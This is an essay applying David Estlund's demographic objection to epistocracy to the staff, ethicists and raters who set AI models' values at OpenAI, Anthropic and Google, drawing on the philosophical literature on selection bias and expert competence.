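# Demographic and Interest Biases of AI Lab Staff and Ethicists as Objections to Letting Experts Set AI Values

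## Who decides what AI systems value, and the case for leaving it to experts

Setting an AI system's values means deciding what it should treat as good, harmful, permitted or forbidden. Such decisions come up constantly with chatbots, such as whether to help someone plan a tobacco company, how to answer a question about abortion, or when to refuse a question about drugs. For the most widely used systems, the people who make these decisions mostly work for a few companies or are paid by them. One defence of this arrangement is that they know more than the public does. The American philosopher David Estlund's reply, known as the demographic objection, is that a knowledgeable group may disproportionately have traits that damage its judgement enough to cancel the benefit of its knowledge. How strongly this objection applies to AI companies depends first on what these people decide and what entitles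 them to decide it, and then on who they are.

### How values get into a model

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting one word fragment at a time. A developer first trains such a model on an enormous body of writing, from which it learns grammar, facts, and attitudes that nobody chose individually. Developers make most of their deliberate choices about its values afterwards, through written rules, ratings by people and other models, and the choice of tests.

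A model specification is a company's written statement of how its model should behave and what it should value. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which neither users nor the businesses building on the model can switch off, from defaults, which they can change. A hard rule stops the model from helping a user with a bomb. A user who asks for a roast, a string of comic insults, generally gets one, because the user's request outranks the policy against abuse. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model dwells on the need to justify the venture ethically. In deciding this, people at OpenAI took a moral position, which one may or may not share, about when the model should keep quiet.

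A document by itself changes nothing in the model. To carry values across, developers use raters, people whom they pay to compare, score or write answers. In the usual set-up a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The developer then fits a second program, a reward model, which gives each answer A a score r(A), such that the chance of a rater preferring A to B comes out as

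P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If the scores are equal, a rater is equally likely to pick either answer, and if A leads by one point, a rater will pick A about 73 per cent of the time. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. The score reflects only what the raters chose, even if they chose badly. Training can also exaggerate a majority preference. If raters prefer A by three to one, a model trained to maximise the score may give A nearly every time, so the quarter who preferred B have little effect on its answers.

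Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers also let a model do the rating. The rating model receives the written principles and picks whichever answer fits them better. Anthropic made this method prominent under the name Constitutional AI. Human choices still shape the process through the wording of the principles and through the rating model's earlier training, which affects how it interprets them. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, a podcast of the legal publication Lawfare, discuss how Anthropic uses its principles both in supervised learning, where the model imitates example answers, and in reinforcement learning. OpenAI concedes that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then go wrong in a new situation.

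The choice of tests determines which of those failures anybody notices. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes gathering test prompts through a mix of model generation and review by human experts, and in March 2026 the company released a set of scenarios meant to cover as many of the Spec's assertions as possible with a small number of examples. Somebody has to pick the examples and define a pass. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) observed that nobody had systematically audited whether models follow their developers' published guidelines. It proposed, as a minimum standard, that a model should consistently satisfy its developer's specification when the developer's own evaluator models judge it. This standard tests consistency, so a model could fully meet it while following rules that most people would reject.

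Refusal rules are the part of an AI system's values that users see most plainly. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* lists outputs that Gemini should avoid, including sexual material that exploits children and instructions for suicide or self-harm, a category that includes eating disorders. Hardly anyone objects to these categories. People disagree about how to apply them, for example when somebody must decide whether a question about a ten-day fast falls under one.

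### Who writes the rules at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI published its current Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The accompanying notice, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, presents the document as resting on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI says that it writes the Spec, sets boundaries and trains models to respect them, while developers direct their applications inside those boundaries and users direct the model's work subject to both. In March 2026, OpenAI said that any employee may comment or propose a change, that dozens have contributed text, and that research, engineering, product, safety, policy, legal and communications staff all weigh in before a broad group from different departments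 approves the final version. OpenAI also takes public feedback and has run exercises to gather input from ordinary people, but approval stays inside the company.

Even small edits can set values, because they can change whether a principle counts as "style" or "value", or whether users can override it. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October text with its predecessor. He found that OpenAI had cut back two whole sections, "Love humanity" and "Be curious", as part of what it called retiring style guidance, and he objected that loving humanity is not a style. He also found that OpenAI had moved the rule on controlling the side effects of a model's actions from the level that no user can override to a level that users can, though the change may matter little in practice.

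Amanda Askell, who heads work on the model's personality at Anthropic, wrote most of the long document that describes the intended character of the company's model, Claude. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduced the document and calls it a crucial part of training. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists Askell and Joe Carlsmith as lead authors, then Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan and Holden Karnofsky, then "several Claude models" and many other contributors. Colleagues and external reviewers gave feedback, and Mint's *Why Anthropic Is Asking Religious Leaders About AI Consciousness* relays a New York Times report that the company spent months consulting religious scholars and philosophers. The online edition of *Claude's Constitution* describes the document as the final authority on Anthropic's vision for Claude, and the company aims to keep all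 other guidance and training for its general-access models consistent with it.

Observers disagree on how far the two companies' approaches have converged. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* likened the October revision to Anthropic's use of a written constitution. Mowshowitz thought the contrast had, if anything, widened, since OpenAI still writes principles and rules of action while Anthropic tries to describe a character. The difference affects who holds power, because people who write rules can foresee more of the results than people who describe good character. A description leaves more to the model's interpretation, which training data and raters have also shaped.

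Google, whose DeepMind laboratory develops Gemini, publishes shorter statements and names no authors. In *Our approach to the Gemini app*, Google says it trains the model to follow a narrow set of policy guidelines, and that on divisive topics Gemini should present several points of view unless the user asks for one. Google's trust and safety teams work with external raters on red-teaming, which means attacking the model to find its faults. Google also says it depends on "a global network of raters" to help train and test Gemini. In each company's account, employees make the decisions, while outsiders advise, rate or complain.

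### Ownership, default and competence

A company could defend its hold on these decisions on quite different grounds, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

An AI lab might claim the right to set its systems' values because it owns the systems. On this view, OpenAI built GPT and pays to run it, so it may decide how GPT behaves, just as a newspaper's owner decides the paper's editorial line. The owner doesn't have to claim to be wiser than the readers. Anyone who rejects this argument has to argue about property, market power, or the limits of what a firm may do with a product that hundreds of millions of people use.

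A company might also argue that it sets its models' values by default. A model with no specification still behaves in some way, and that behaviour would come from the training text and the raters' habits. Somebody has to make the choices, the company is in a position to make them, and no one else has taken the job. This is a modest justification, and if a legislature or an international body offered a workable specification of its own, the company would need another reason to keep control.

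Another kind of argument, the appeal to competence, is that the company's people should decide because they will decide better. This is an argument for epistocracy, which gives more power to those who know more, because they know more. John Stuart Mill's 1861 proposal to give educated citizens extra votes is a standard example. A surgeon who owns a hospital has both power and knowledge, but the arrangement is epistocratic only if the knowledge is what justifies the power.

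The demographic objection applies only to the claim that experts will decide better because they know more. Even if it succeeded completely against OpenAI's staff, OpenAI could still say that it owns the model or that nobody else is doing the work, and critics would need other arguments. But neither ownership nor the lack of an alternative gives the public any reason to think that the resulting values are good. To give one, a company has to say something about the people who chose the values or how they chose them.

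### The case for expert value-setting

The companies make a cautious version of this argument. Google says it draws on "the expertise and processes developed over the years" through research, user feedback and consultation with experts. OpenAI gives a fuller argument. It says model behaviour and its effects are too complicated for any one person to hold in mind, but that with many contributors and reviewers from different functions "we can improve quality and increase confidence".

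The strongest case for leaving AI values to experts is that setting them takes skill and practice. Almost everyone wants an assistant to be honest and warm, but OpenAI had to decide in its Model Spec what the model should do when the two conflict. It chose to have the model follow norms of politeness but not tell white lies. Reaching such an answer means finding the hard cases, writing examples close to the line and checking the new rule against the old ones. It also takes knowledge of how training goes wrong, since a sensible rule can produce a bad habit. People who do this every day will spot problems that a voter or a survey respondent would miss. OpenAI also reports being pleasantly surprised that its staff often reach real consensus once they make themselves write the trade-offs down precisely.

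Doubts about democratic control of AI also support the case for leaving it to experts. In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, Johannes Himmelreich (2022) opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He raises five objections, beginning with the charge that the demand rests on weak grounds, and counts the expense of democratic participation against it. An essay for Publix, by a writer with a forthcoming book called *Democratizing AI*, sets out the most common objection, which is that democracies should not be trusted with the most powerful technology there is because they move slowly, change course capriciously, fall for misinformation and may ignore scientific and technical expertise. The essayist accepts that democracies are imperfect but rejects the conclusion. *Don't Give up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (2025) argues that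 eight sceptical arguments that seem plausible at first are all misconceptions, but allows that democratisation may have real drawbacks.

Himmelreich's paper supports the companies less than its title suggests, because he would leave control of AI to existing political institutions rather than to company staff such as OpenAI's policy team. If his objections hold, they weaken one alternative to expert rule inside companies but not another, ordinary government.

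The companies' own argument also has a gap. Lab staff plainly know more than the public about how a rule will behave once a model has trained on it, but this technical knowledge does not tell them which trade-off is right. OpenAI comes close to admitting this when it explains why an intelligent model could not simply work out its own values: "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" in ethics. The same reason applies to intelligent employees. OpenAI also says that it does not want to be in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level, which is odd for a company that would let its own experts set AI values. And consensus among colleagues is good evidence only if they would have disagreed had they been wrong, whereas people who share an outlook agree easily whether or not they are right.

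A defender of leaving AI values to experts can argue that moral judgement, like any other skill, improves with study and practice, so people who have thought hard about ethics deserve more say than people who have not. This is a serious position, and the demographic objection challenges it directly.

### Bias, ignorance and interest

Experts can fail through ignorance, bias or interest, and the case for relying on them addresses only some of these failures. Ignorance is the lack of a relevant fact, as when a rater marks an answer as harmless because they do not know it contains a slur in another dialect. Bias is a consistent tilt in judgement that remains even when someone knows the facts. A policy writer may know what a religious fast involves and still tend to class questions about fasting as questions about self-harm. Interest is a stake in the outcome. An employee who owns shares in the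 company, for example, may come to see the refusal that avoids a lawsuit as the best answer for the user.

More information would correct the rater's mistake but not the policy writer's bias, because the policy writer already had the information. Adding colleagues with the same upbringing would only reinforce that bias. The shareholder's case is slightly different, since having an interest does not by itself distort judgement, and companies sometimes state their interests openly. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals. The company's 2026 account of its goals still includes maintaining its "license to operate", alongside a commitment to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. Readers can allow for a declared goal. Interest bias is a tilt towards outcomes that benefit the person judging, whether or not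 that person notices. It is harder to allow for because the judgement appears to be about something else.

Three groups influence AI values enough for these failures to matter, and each has a different claim to expertise. Laboratory staff, including safety researchers, write and approve the specifications, choose the tests, and know how models behave. Professional ethicists draft, review or advise, and know the arguments about right and wrong. Paid raters supply many of the judgements from which reward models learn. Their claim to expertise is the weakest, since they often apply instructions that somebody else wrote, but reward models learn the score r(A) from the raters' choices, not from the instructions.

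## Estlund's demographic objection, step by step

Estlund developed the demographic objection in reply to Mill's plan to give educated people extra votes. He published it in the essay *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003) and revised it for a chapter of *Democratic Authority* (2008). He thought Mill's plan was probably the most formidable case for epistocracy, and that if it failed, other versions were unlikely to succeed.

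### What Mill proposed and what Estlund concedes

Mill wanted a literacy test for voters and extra votes for people with higher education. He feared that the largest class, which was also the least educated, could control politics without having to give anyone else its reasons. He also thought that political institutions should recognise that some opinions are worth more than others.

Estlund regards Mill's proposal as better than Plato's, which gave all power to a wise few. Aristotle had already found a weakness in rule by the few, since even the wisest person usually decides better after deliberating with the next wisest, just as the top several candidates in an exam would score higher working together than the best one would alone. Mill kept the benefit of many voices by letting almost everyone vote, and added the benefit of education by giving better-educated people two or three votes.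 He also avoided having to say who is wise, since officials can check whether someone has a degree.

Estlund concedes to Mill that some political decisions are better than others and that some citizens know better than the rest which ones they are. He also supposes that these citizens would act on their knowledge for the common good. He denies only that their knowledge gives them authority. He replies to anyone who infers authority from knowledge, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

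### Two claims that are easy to confuse

Estlund grants Mill that a well-educated population will, other things equal, rule more wisely than a badly educated one. By education he means things like literacy, some history and economics, and knowledge of how the government works. But Mill also needs the claim that, where only some citizens are well educated, giving them more votes would make government wiser. Estlund thinks a reasonable person can deny this.

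Someone can accept the claim about the population and still reject extra votes, as a made-up example shows. Suppose citizens vote on questions that have right answers, and an uneducated citizen without a certain prejudice gets 60 per cent of them right. Education adds 6 points and the prejudice takes off 10. If 80 per cent of the educated have the prejudice, against 20 per cent of everyone else, the educated score 60 + 6 − 8 = 58 on average, and the others score 60 − 2 = 58. Every uneducated citizen would vote better with an education, provided that schooling did not spread the prejudice. Yet extra votes for the already educated would not improve the results, and would make them worse if the prejudice took off 11 points instead of 10.

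The demographic objection is that the educated "may disproportionately have epistemically damaging features", as Estlund puts it, meaning traits that harm their judgement. His example is racism. If the people who sought education were more racist than others even after receiving it, their racism might cancel the benefit of what they had learned.

He also applies the objection to the literacy tests that southern American states used until the Voting Rights Act of 1965 banned them. Most critics called the tests unfair, and Estlund adds that by keeping poor black citizens from voting, they deprived elections of an important perspective on one of the country's worst injustices. Thomas Mulligan, in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, calls the example a straw man, because officials designed those tests to exclude African-Americans and made them so hard that any reader of English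 would have struggled. His complaint about the example is fair, but Estlund's main argument relies on a literacy test that isn't rigged.

### How little the objector has to prove

Estlund holds that coercing people is legitimate only if every "qualified" point of view could accept the justification for it. He never fully defines "qualified", but he uses it roughly as other philosophers use "reasonable". A qualified view can be mistaken, so an atheist's objection that the pope doesn't know God's will counts even if the pope does know it. But a view isn't qualified just because somebody holds it, so a man's objection to equal votes carries no weight if he objects because he thinks his own race should rule.

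Under Estlund's standard, Mill's critics need only show that someone could reasonably believe that educated people judge worse. They don't have to prove that this is true, or even probable. Other people may reasonably believe the opposite, but Mill is the one who wants to give some citizens extra power, so reasonable disagreement about his justification is enough to defeat it. Mill seems to have accepted something similar. *Why Not Epistocracy?* quotes him as saying that a person with less influence must be able to understand the grounds for someone else's greater influence and see that they are just.

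Estlund rejects a quicker reply to Mill, which he calls the deference objection. According to this objection, nobody is bound to surrender their moral judgement to experts, so anyone could look at the results of extra votes, deny that they were good, and conclude that the educated were not so wise. Estlund replies that by the same reasoning anyone could deny that educating the whole population improves government, or that any arrangement works better than another. He adds that, at any date, a person can believe both that an arrangement tends to produce better decisions in the long run and that its decisions so far have been bad. He wants an objection that counts against extra votes without also counting against the value of education, and the demographic objection does this.

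### From race and class to traits nobody has named

If too many graduates are white, rich or male, a supporter of Mill can try to repair the plan by giving the extra votes only to a subset of graduates that matches the population by race, class and gender. Estlund calls this demographically correcting the group, and it works as long as there are enough graduates of each kind. If a critic then objects that religion is still out of proportion, officials can correct for that too, and they can do the same for sexual orientation.

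The critic may then suspect that the corrected group still contains too many racists or sexists. Estlund calls such traits "empirically latent features" because no realistic survey could settle the question. He thinks someone might have decent reasons to suspect hidden prejudice in a privileged group, even if others dispute those reasons. He compares this to suspecting that educated people lean liberal or conservative before there was any way to check. He does not think a suspicion deserves respect merely because nobody can refute it, since the same is true of many beliefs about ghosts and conspiracies.

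The critic can go further and object without naming any trait, because education may be accompanied by a trait that damages judgement and that nobody has thought of. Estlund calls such traits conjectural features. In *Why Not Epistocracy?* he imagines that highly educated people turn out, for complicated reasons, to be more sexually frustrated than others, and so govern with an irrational puritanism. Researchers could test for this trait, but his point is that there may be others that nobody has thought to test for.

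Estlund tests the idea on a corrected literacy test. He imagines a sample of literate people that matches the whole population by race, class and gender. Each person in the sample gets two votes, and everyone else gets one, including the literate people left out to make the sample match. This removes the known distortions and keeps the benefit of literacy. Estlund still thinks it is reasonable to object to the scheme, because some unknown distortion may survive the correction. He sees no reason why the same objection would be unreasonable against any other educational test.

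This is the weakest part of the argument. Estlund supports conjectural objections by pointing to the history of arrangements that privileged some citizens over others. Given that history, people can be suspicious without being crazy or malicious. But he has no general account of which objections are reasonable. He challenges his opponents to say on what grounds they would exclude this one, and goes no further. Readers who don't find his verdict on the corrected literacy test intuitive will find little else to persuade them.

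### Self-interest and good faith

Many people would object more simply that those with extra votes will favour themselves. In a section of the 2003 essay that he left out of the 2008 chapter, Estlund argues that this is a special form of the demographic objection. Suppose the educated were a random sample of the population in their interests, and everyone voted selfishly. The extra votes would then favour no particular interest, provided the group was not too small and its decisions were general laws that applied to everyone. Selfish voting distorts the result only if the group's interests differ from everyone else's, for example because only rich men go to university. The complaint about selfishness therefore depends on the group being unrepresentative.

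The demographic objection is broader, because it applies even if nobody is selfish. Evidence that a group is sincere therefore does not answer it. Estlund assumes throughout that the educated mean well and give full weight to everyone's interests as far as they understand them. He argues that they may still understand those interests badly, because class, race or upbringing affects what they notice and what seems normal to them. Landa and Pevnick (2019), who describe the demographic objection as one of two standard objections to epistocracy, likewise say that the bias may be unintentional.

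Estlund's treatment of self-interest needs a change before it can apply to AI companies, because people who work for the same company share an interest in its success, while voters with the same level of education may have quite different interests. Sampling OpenAI's staff by race or class would not make them a random sample in this respect. Unlike a general law, which might affect the company and its users in the same way, a rule that protects the company from lawsuits affects them differently. So Estlund's condition for selfishness to be harmless is not met.

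### Bad judgement and unfair power

Philosophers use "demographic objection" for at least two complaints. One is that giving some social groups more power than others is unjust in itself, however well they use it. The other is that the favoured groups will use it badly. Estlund makes the second complaint, and he says he is not relying on equal respect or fair procedure. Gibbons, in *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?*, describes this epistemic version similarly, saying that politically knowledgeable people can also have other attributes that compromise their ability to make sound political decisions.

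In *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?*, Jason Brennan (2018) replies to the complaint about injustice by arguing that a concern for fair procedure does not lead to equal votes for everyone. He also argues that some forms of epistocracy escape the complaint that it would help the advantaged and harm the disadvantaged. This second complaint overlaps with Estlund's but is narrower, because a biased group could also make decisions that are bad for everyone, including itself.

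In the case of AI, critics who complain of unfairness must explain why the public has a right to an equal say in how a private company's product behaves, but critics who use Estlund's version don't have to, because they dispute only the company's appeal to competence.

### Mulligan's charge that no government could pass

Mulligan argues that if suspicions like Estlund's defeat epistocracy, they defeat every form of government. Under what he calls the viability constraint, an objection to a political arrangement is sound only if it does not also rule out every other plausible arrangement. Since most philosophers think democracy is justifiable if anything is, he checks whether the demographic objection would rule out democracy too.

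Mulligan starts by granting democracy a benefit, as Estlund did with education. He takes it from Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that if voters judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each is even slightly more likely than not to be right, a majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. In Mulligan's example, a majority vote among more than 2,633 people who are each right 52 per cent of the time is more reliable than a despot who is right 98 per cent of the time. Mulligan then says that voters may share biases that cancel this benefit, citing economists and political scientists who have studied such biases. He can also conjecture, in Estlund's style, that because American democracy wrongly denied the vote to African-Americans, women, Native Americans and young adults, it may be wrongly excluding some other group today. Mulligan thinks that this is a bad argument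 against democracy, but that Estlund cannot reject it.

Estlund concedes that equal voting cannot be defended on grounds of superior wisdom either, but he argues that unequal voting needs an extra justification. Under majority rule, the people who lose one vote may win the next, whereas unequal voting makes some people formally and permanently subject to others. This extra relation of rule is what needs justifying. Doubting that the educated are wiser therefore removes Mill's reason for unequal votes but does not weaken the case for equal ones, which never depended on anyone's being wiser.

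Mulligan raises several objections to this answer. One is that Mill's plan also gives everybody a vote, so if universal suffrage is the default, Mill's plan is protected too. This objection fails because Estlund says in his chapter on Mill that the default is equal voting. Another is that citizens of democracies already obey agency officials whom they cannot directly control. Estlund could answer that he does not want to abolish such offices, and that a state can justify them without claiming that the officials are wiser than everyone else. Mulligan's best objection is that if power always needs a justification, the natural default is no government at all, and democracy must be justified from there. Estlund agrees that democracy needs a justification, and most of his book tries to provide one. But part of his case is that democracy makes fairly good decisions, at least better than chance,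 and a determined critic could raise conjectural features against that claim as well.

Mulligan is right about conjectural features. He argues that nobody could verify a latent feature or produce enough evidence to dispel a conjectural one, and that a reasonable objection needs at least some evidence. He sees three possible responses: accept that no government is legitimate, give up the idea that power must be justifiable to everyone, or find a stricter definition of "reasonable". He prefers the third but does not supply a definition. But he goes too far in concluding that any attempt to disqualify a political arrangement on demographic grounds will fail. If one group has a documented bias that bears on the decision and another group lacks it, the objection counts more against the first group than the second, and the viability constraint is satisfied.

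### Lippert-Rasmussen's critique

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), accepts that traits like those Estlund describes would, where they exist, weaken the case for extra votes. But he points out that educated members of a prejudiced majority might be less prejudiced than its other members, in which case extra votes for the educated would reduce the effect of prejudice. He thinks it very unlikely that everything that improves political judgement comes with something that cancels the improvement.

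Estlund could reply that he never claimed the educated are worse, only that a person may reasonably think so. Lippert-Rasmussen answers that psychologists could survey how biases are distributed, and if they found that the educated were much less biased, a citizen who knew the results could no longer reasonably object. Estlund might appeal to biases that no survey can detect, but this becomes less reasonable as the surveys become more thorough. The demographic objection therefore seems as strong as the evidence for the traits in question, at least where evidence is available.

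Lippert-Rasmussen considers two arguments from conjectural features. One appeals to the bare possibility of an unknown bias, and the other to the fact that people have overlooked such biases before. He thinks both fail. A voting scheme has to be either equal or unequal, and unknown biases could spoil either one, so a critic cannot consistently cite them against unequal voting alone. The best reply is again that equal voting does not rest on a claim to superior wisdom. This reply works if people have some other reason, such as fairness, to treat equal voting as the default. If all that matters is which scheme will produce better decisions, unknown biases on both sides give no reason to prefer either.

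Lippert-Rasmussen also raises the case of children. Adults deny children the vote partly because they think themselves better judges, and men once gave the same reason for denying it to women. Someone could therefore suspect adults of an unrecognised bias on the same historical grounds. Estlund is inclined to defend excluding children, but in a footnote to *Why Not Epistocracy?* he admits the case is an important challenge to his main argument.

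Lippert-Rasmussen offers another reason to doubt that experts should rule. Unlike Estlund's argument, it does not depend on the experts being biased. The options open to a government may depend on who makes the decisions. People may resist a policy that experts impose but cooperate with one they helped choose, or work harder to carry it out. A second-best policy chosen by the public could then turn out better than the best policy chosen by experts, even if everyone agreed on who the experts were.

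### The argument restated for AI

For people who set the values of AI systems, the argument runs as follows.

1. Some answers to the question of what an AI system should treat as good, harmful, permitted or forbidden are better than others. This is a philosophical premise, and the companies' appeal to competence already assumes it.
2. Knowledge of AI systems, and practice in moral reasoning, help people to find the better answers, other things equal. This is partly empirical. Estlund would grant it for the sake of argument, as he granted the value of education.
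3. The staff, ethicists and raters who set values disproportionately have certain backgrounds, beliefs and interests. This is empirical.
4. Some of these traits damage their judgement about values. This is partly empirical, but it also requires a view about which judgements are good.
5. The damage is, or may reasonably be thought to be, large enough to cancel the benefit of their knowledge. This is empirical in the same qualified way.
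6. Their judgement affects what the models do. This too is empirical. When citizens vote, the law says how their votes count, whereas a company's written rule may or may not change a model's behaviour.
7. People who claim power over others because they know more must be able to justify that claim to those others beyond reasonable rejection. This is a moral premise.

If all seven hold, these people's greater knowledge does not justify letting them set AI values. It does not follow that the public would choose better.

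The moral premise is harder to defend for companies than for states. Estlund applies it to legitimate coercion, by which he mainly means threats of violence or prison, and OpenAI cannot imprison anyone. He also says that a doctor's right to treat people comes mainly from their consent and only secondarily from expertise. Somebody who chooses to use Claude is more like a patient than a citizen. The comparison with a citizen fits better when people have no choice, as when an employer uses a model to sort job applications. For people who do choose, critics can rely on the weaker premise that when a company asks the public to trust its values because its people know more, the public may examine that claim and reasonably reject it, whether or not the company is entitled to keep setting those values.

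Estlund's answer to Mulligan is also weaker here. If Mill's case for extra votes fails, we can fall back on equal voting, but if a company's appeal to competence fails, no equal scheme exists to replace it, and the company will probably go on deciding as owner or by default. Critics who propose a public vote or a citizens' panel would be asking for a new arrangement, which unknown biases could also spoil. They therefore need more than conjectural features. They need evidence about particular traits of the people who set AI values, and some reason to think that those traits affect the decisions. The claim that the damage cancels the benefit is the hardest to support, because it requires comparing what knowledge adds with what bias takes away. In the made-up example above, both were percentages of right answers, but people who disagree about whether a chatbot should answer a question about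 abortion have no agreed list of right answers.

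## Why knowing more need not mean judging better

Estlund suspected that education might come with traits that spoil people's judgement, but he said little about why the two would go together. The political theorists Sean Ingham and David Wiens offer a general explanation in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy* (2021). They argue that whatever leads some people to become knowledgeable often shapes their opinions in other ways, and that these other influences can cancel the benefit of their knowledge even if nobody in the group is prejudiced or selfish.

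### The gap between two claims about competence

Ingham and Wiens found no explicit argument that competent citizens vote better, so they reconstructed a four-step one. They define "measurable competence" as knowledge or skill that an official can test for and that raises a person's chance of voting for the option that is in fact best.

1. Competence raises a person's chance of voting correctly.
2. So competent citizens are more likely to vote correctly than incompetent ones.
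3. An electorate chosen by a competence test has a larger share of competent people than one that includes every adult.
4. So the average voter in the chosen electorate is more likely to vote correctly than the average voter under universal suffrage.

Step 1 is true by definition, and step 3 is nearly trivial. The problem is the move from step 1 to step 2. Step 1 compares a person with who they would have been without the knowledge, but step 2 compares two groups of people, who may differ in many ways besides what they know.

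Ingham and Wiens illustrate the gap with statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. *Effectiveness of Statins for Primary Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease* notes that randomised trials have shown that statins reduce heart disease in people at high risk. But people who take statins don't necessarily have less heart disease than people who don't, because doctors prescribe them mainly to patients already at high risk. In *Statin prescribing for people with severe mental illnesses*, a cohort study of 16,854 people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, statin users had a higher average risk at the start than non-users. So statin users can have more heart disease than non-users even though each of them would be worse off without the drug.

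Selection can also make a drug look better than it is. Researchers sometimes compare patients who take their statins reliably with patients who don't, but *The effect of adherence to statin therapy on cardiovascular mortality* warns that reliable patients may also live more healthily. Likewise, selecting people for their knowledge could bring in other traits, helpful or harmful.

Statisticians call this kind of distortion selection bias, and a factor that produces it a confounder. In politics, a confounder makes someone more likely to become competent and separately changes how they vote.

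### Opportunity and motive

Ingham and Wiens use a diagram to show how a factor in a person's life, such as growing up among affluent people, affects their vote in two ways. It influences their competence, and it also influences some other attribute, perhaps a cultural attitude, and each of these affects how they vote. A test that selects people for competence therefore also selects them for the other attribute, even if the examiners have never thought about it.

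Some confounders affect people's opportunities to become competent. Ingham and Wiens imagine a test of economics that graduates pass more easily, in a country where a history of racial oppression has given the dominant race better access to university. Party A is the better choice at the next election, and Party B has a record of tolerating racial division. Ingham and Wiens point out that graduates could choose worse without being prejudiced, though the demographic objection usually assumes that prejudice leads them to favour Party B. Members of the minority might distrust Party B because of its record, or more of them might work in unionised jobs and like Party A's links with the labour movement. Either would make people without degrees more likely to pick the better party, for reasons unrelated to why it is better. If Party B were the better choice at the following election, the same loyalties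 would mislead them.

Ingham and Wiens call this sort of confounder contingent because whether it does harm depends on the circumstances. A robust confounder lowers the chance of a correct vote whichever option is correct.

Other confounders affect people's motives. A single vote almost never decides an election, so most citizens gain nothing by studying the candidates. Those who study them anyway are plausibly partisans who enjoy reading what confirms their opinions or want points to use in arguments. If most other citizens are apathetic, a test of political knowledge will mainly pick out partisans. Partisanship is then a robust confounder if one-sided reading makes people worse at recognising the better option. It is only a contingent one if partisans are no worse at this than anybody else but happen to have been mobilised by the wrong party in this election.

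There is some evidence for the link. Hannon (2022), in *Are knowledgeable voters better voters?*, reports that the most politically knowledgeable people tend to be the most partisan, and that strong partisan identity tends to corrupt political thinking. Gibbons (2022), in *Is Epistocracy Irrational?*, urges caution about such findings. In one much-cited set of experiments, the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge used a seventeen-question quiz and classed everyone above the midpoint as sophisticated, so the results reveal little about people with deep expertise. Gibbons mentions suggestive evidence that the best-informed resist partisan influence better than others do. He adds that less informed people seem less biased mainly because they aren't motivated to defend a position. On this account, knowledge doesn't make people partisan, but motivation may produce both the learning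 and the bias, as F does in the diagram. These studies suggest a mechanism but don't measure its size among experts of the sort that AI companies hire.

### When the blind spot outweighs the knowledge

A second invented example, after the one about education and prejudice, leads to a general rule. Suppose everyone starts out judging correctly 60 per cent of the time. Competence adds 10 points, and a blind spot of any kind subtracts 20. The blind spot affects 70 per cent of the experts and 10 per cent of everyone else.

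| | Right without the blind spot | Right with it | Share who have it | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 70% | 50% | 70% | 56% |
| Others | 60% | 40% | 10% | 58% |

Experts score 10 points higher than non-experts both among people with the blind spot and among people without it. Overall, however, experts score 2 points lower, because a much larger share of them have the blind spot. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

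Call the starting accuracy b, the gain from competence g and the harm of the blind spot h. Let p be the share of experts who have the blind spot, and q the share of others. Experts then average b + g − ph, and others average b − qh. Subtracting one from the other gives

experts' advantage = g − (p − q)h.

So experts do better only if g is larger than (p − q)h, meaning that the gain from competence exceeds the harm of the blind spot times the difference in how common it is. Here the gain is 10 and the harm times the difference is 20 × 0.6 = 12, so experts do worse. The starting accuracy doesn't affect the comparison, and neither does a blind spot that is equally common in both groups. If 70 per cent of each group shared one, however harmful, everyone's judgements would be worse, but that wouldn't make experts a worse choice than anyone else. A mild blind spot that only experts had could still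 matter if their knowledge added little.

The rule assumes that the blind spot lowers everyone's score by the same amount. Taber and Lodge suggested that less sophisticated people lack both the motivation and the ability to defend their attitudes, which implies that knowledge may help people hold on to a mistake. If the blind spot lowered experts' scores by 25 points and other people's by 20, the experts' average would fall to 52.5 per cent. Knowledge might equally help some people notice the blind spot, and then the gap would shrink.

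### Competence in setting AI values

Applying the rule to AI companies requires knowing what g measures. Colleagues can test one another mostly on technical skill, which doesn't settle which trade-offs are right. A company that also wanted to hire for moral judgement would have to recognise it in an interview, which is hard without already knowing the right answers. In *Finding the Epistocrats*, Kogelmann (2022) makes a parallel claim about politics. He works out what political competence would be and then argues that supporters of epistocracy have no way to identify the people who have it.

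Judging well also requires knowing what users want, and staff may know less about that than the public does. *On Epistocracy's Epistemic Problem* (2022), a reply to the philosopher María Pía Méndez, describes her argument that a well-informed but homogeneous group would lack reliable information about what less informed citizens want, particularly about how they want policies carried out. For example, a policy writer could understand refusal training thoroughly and have no idea how a refusal reads to a frightened teenager.

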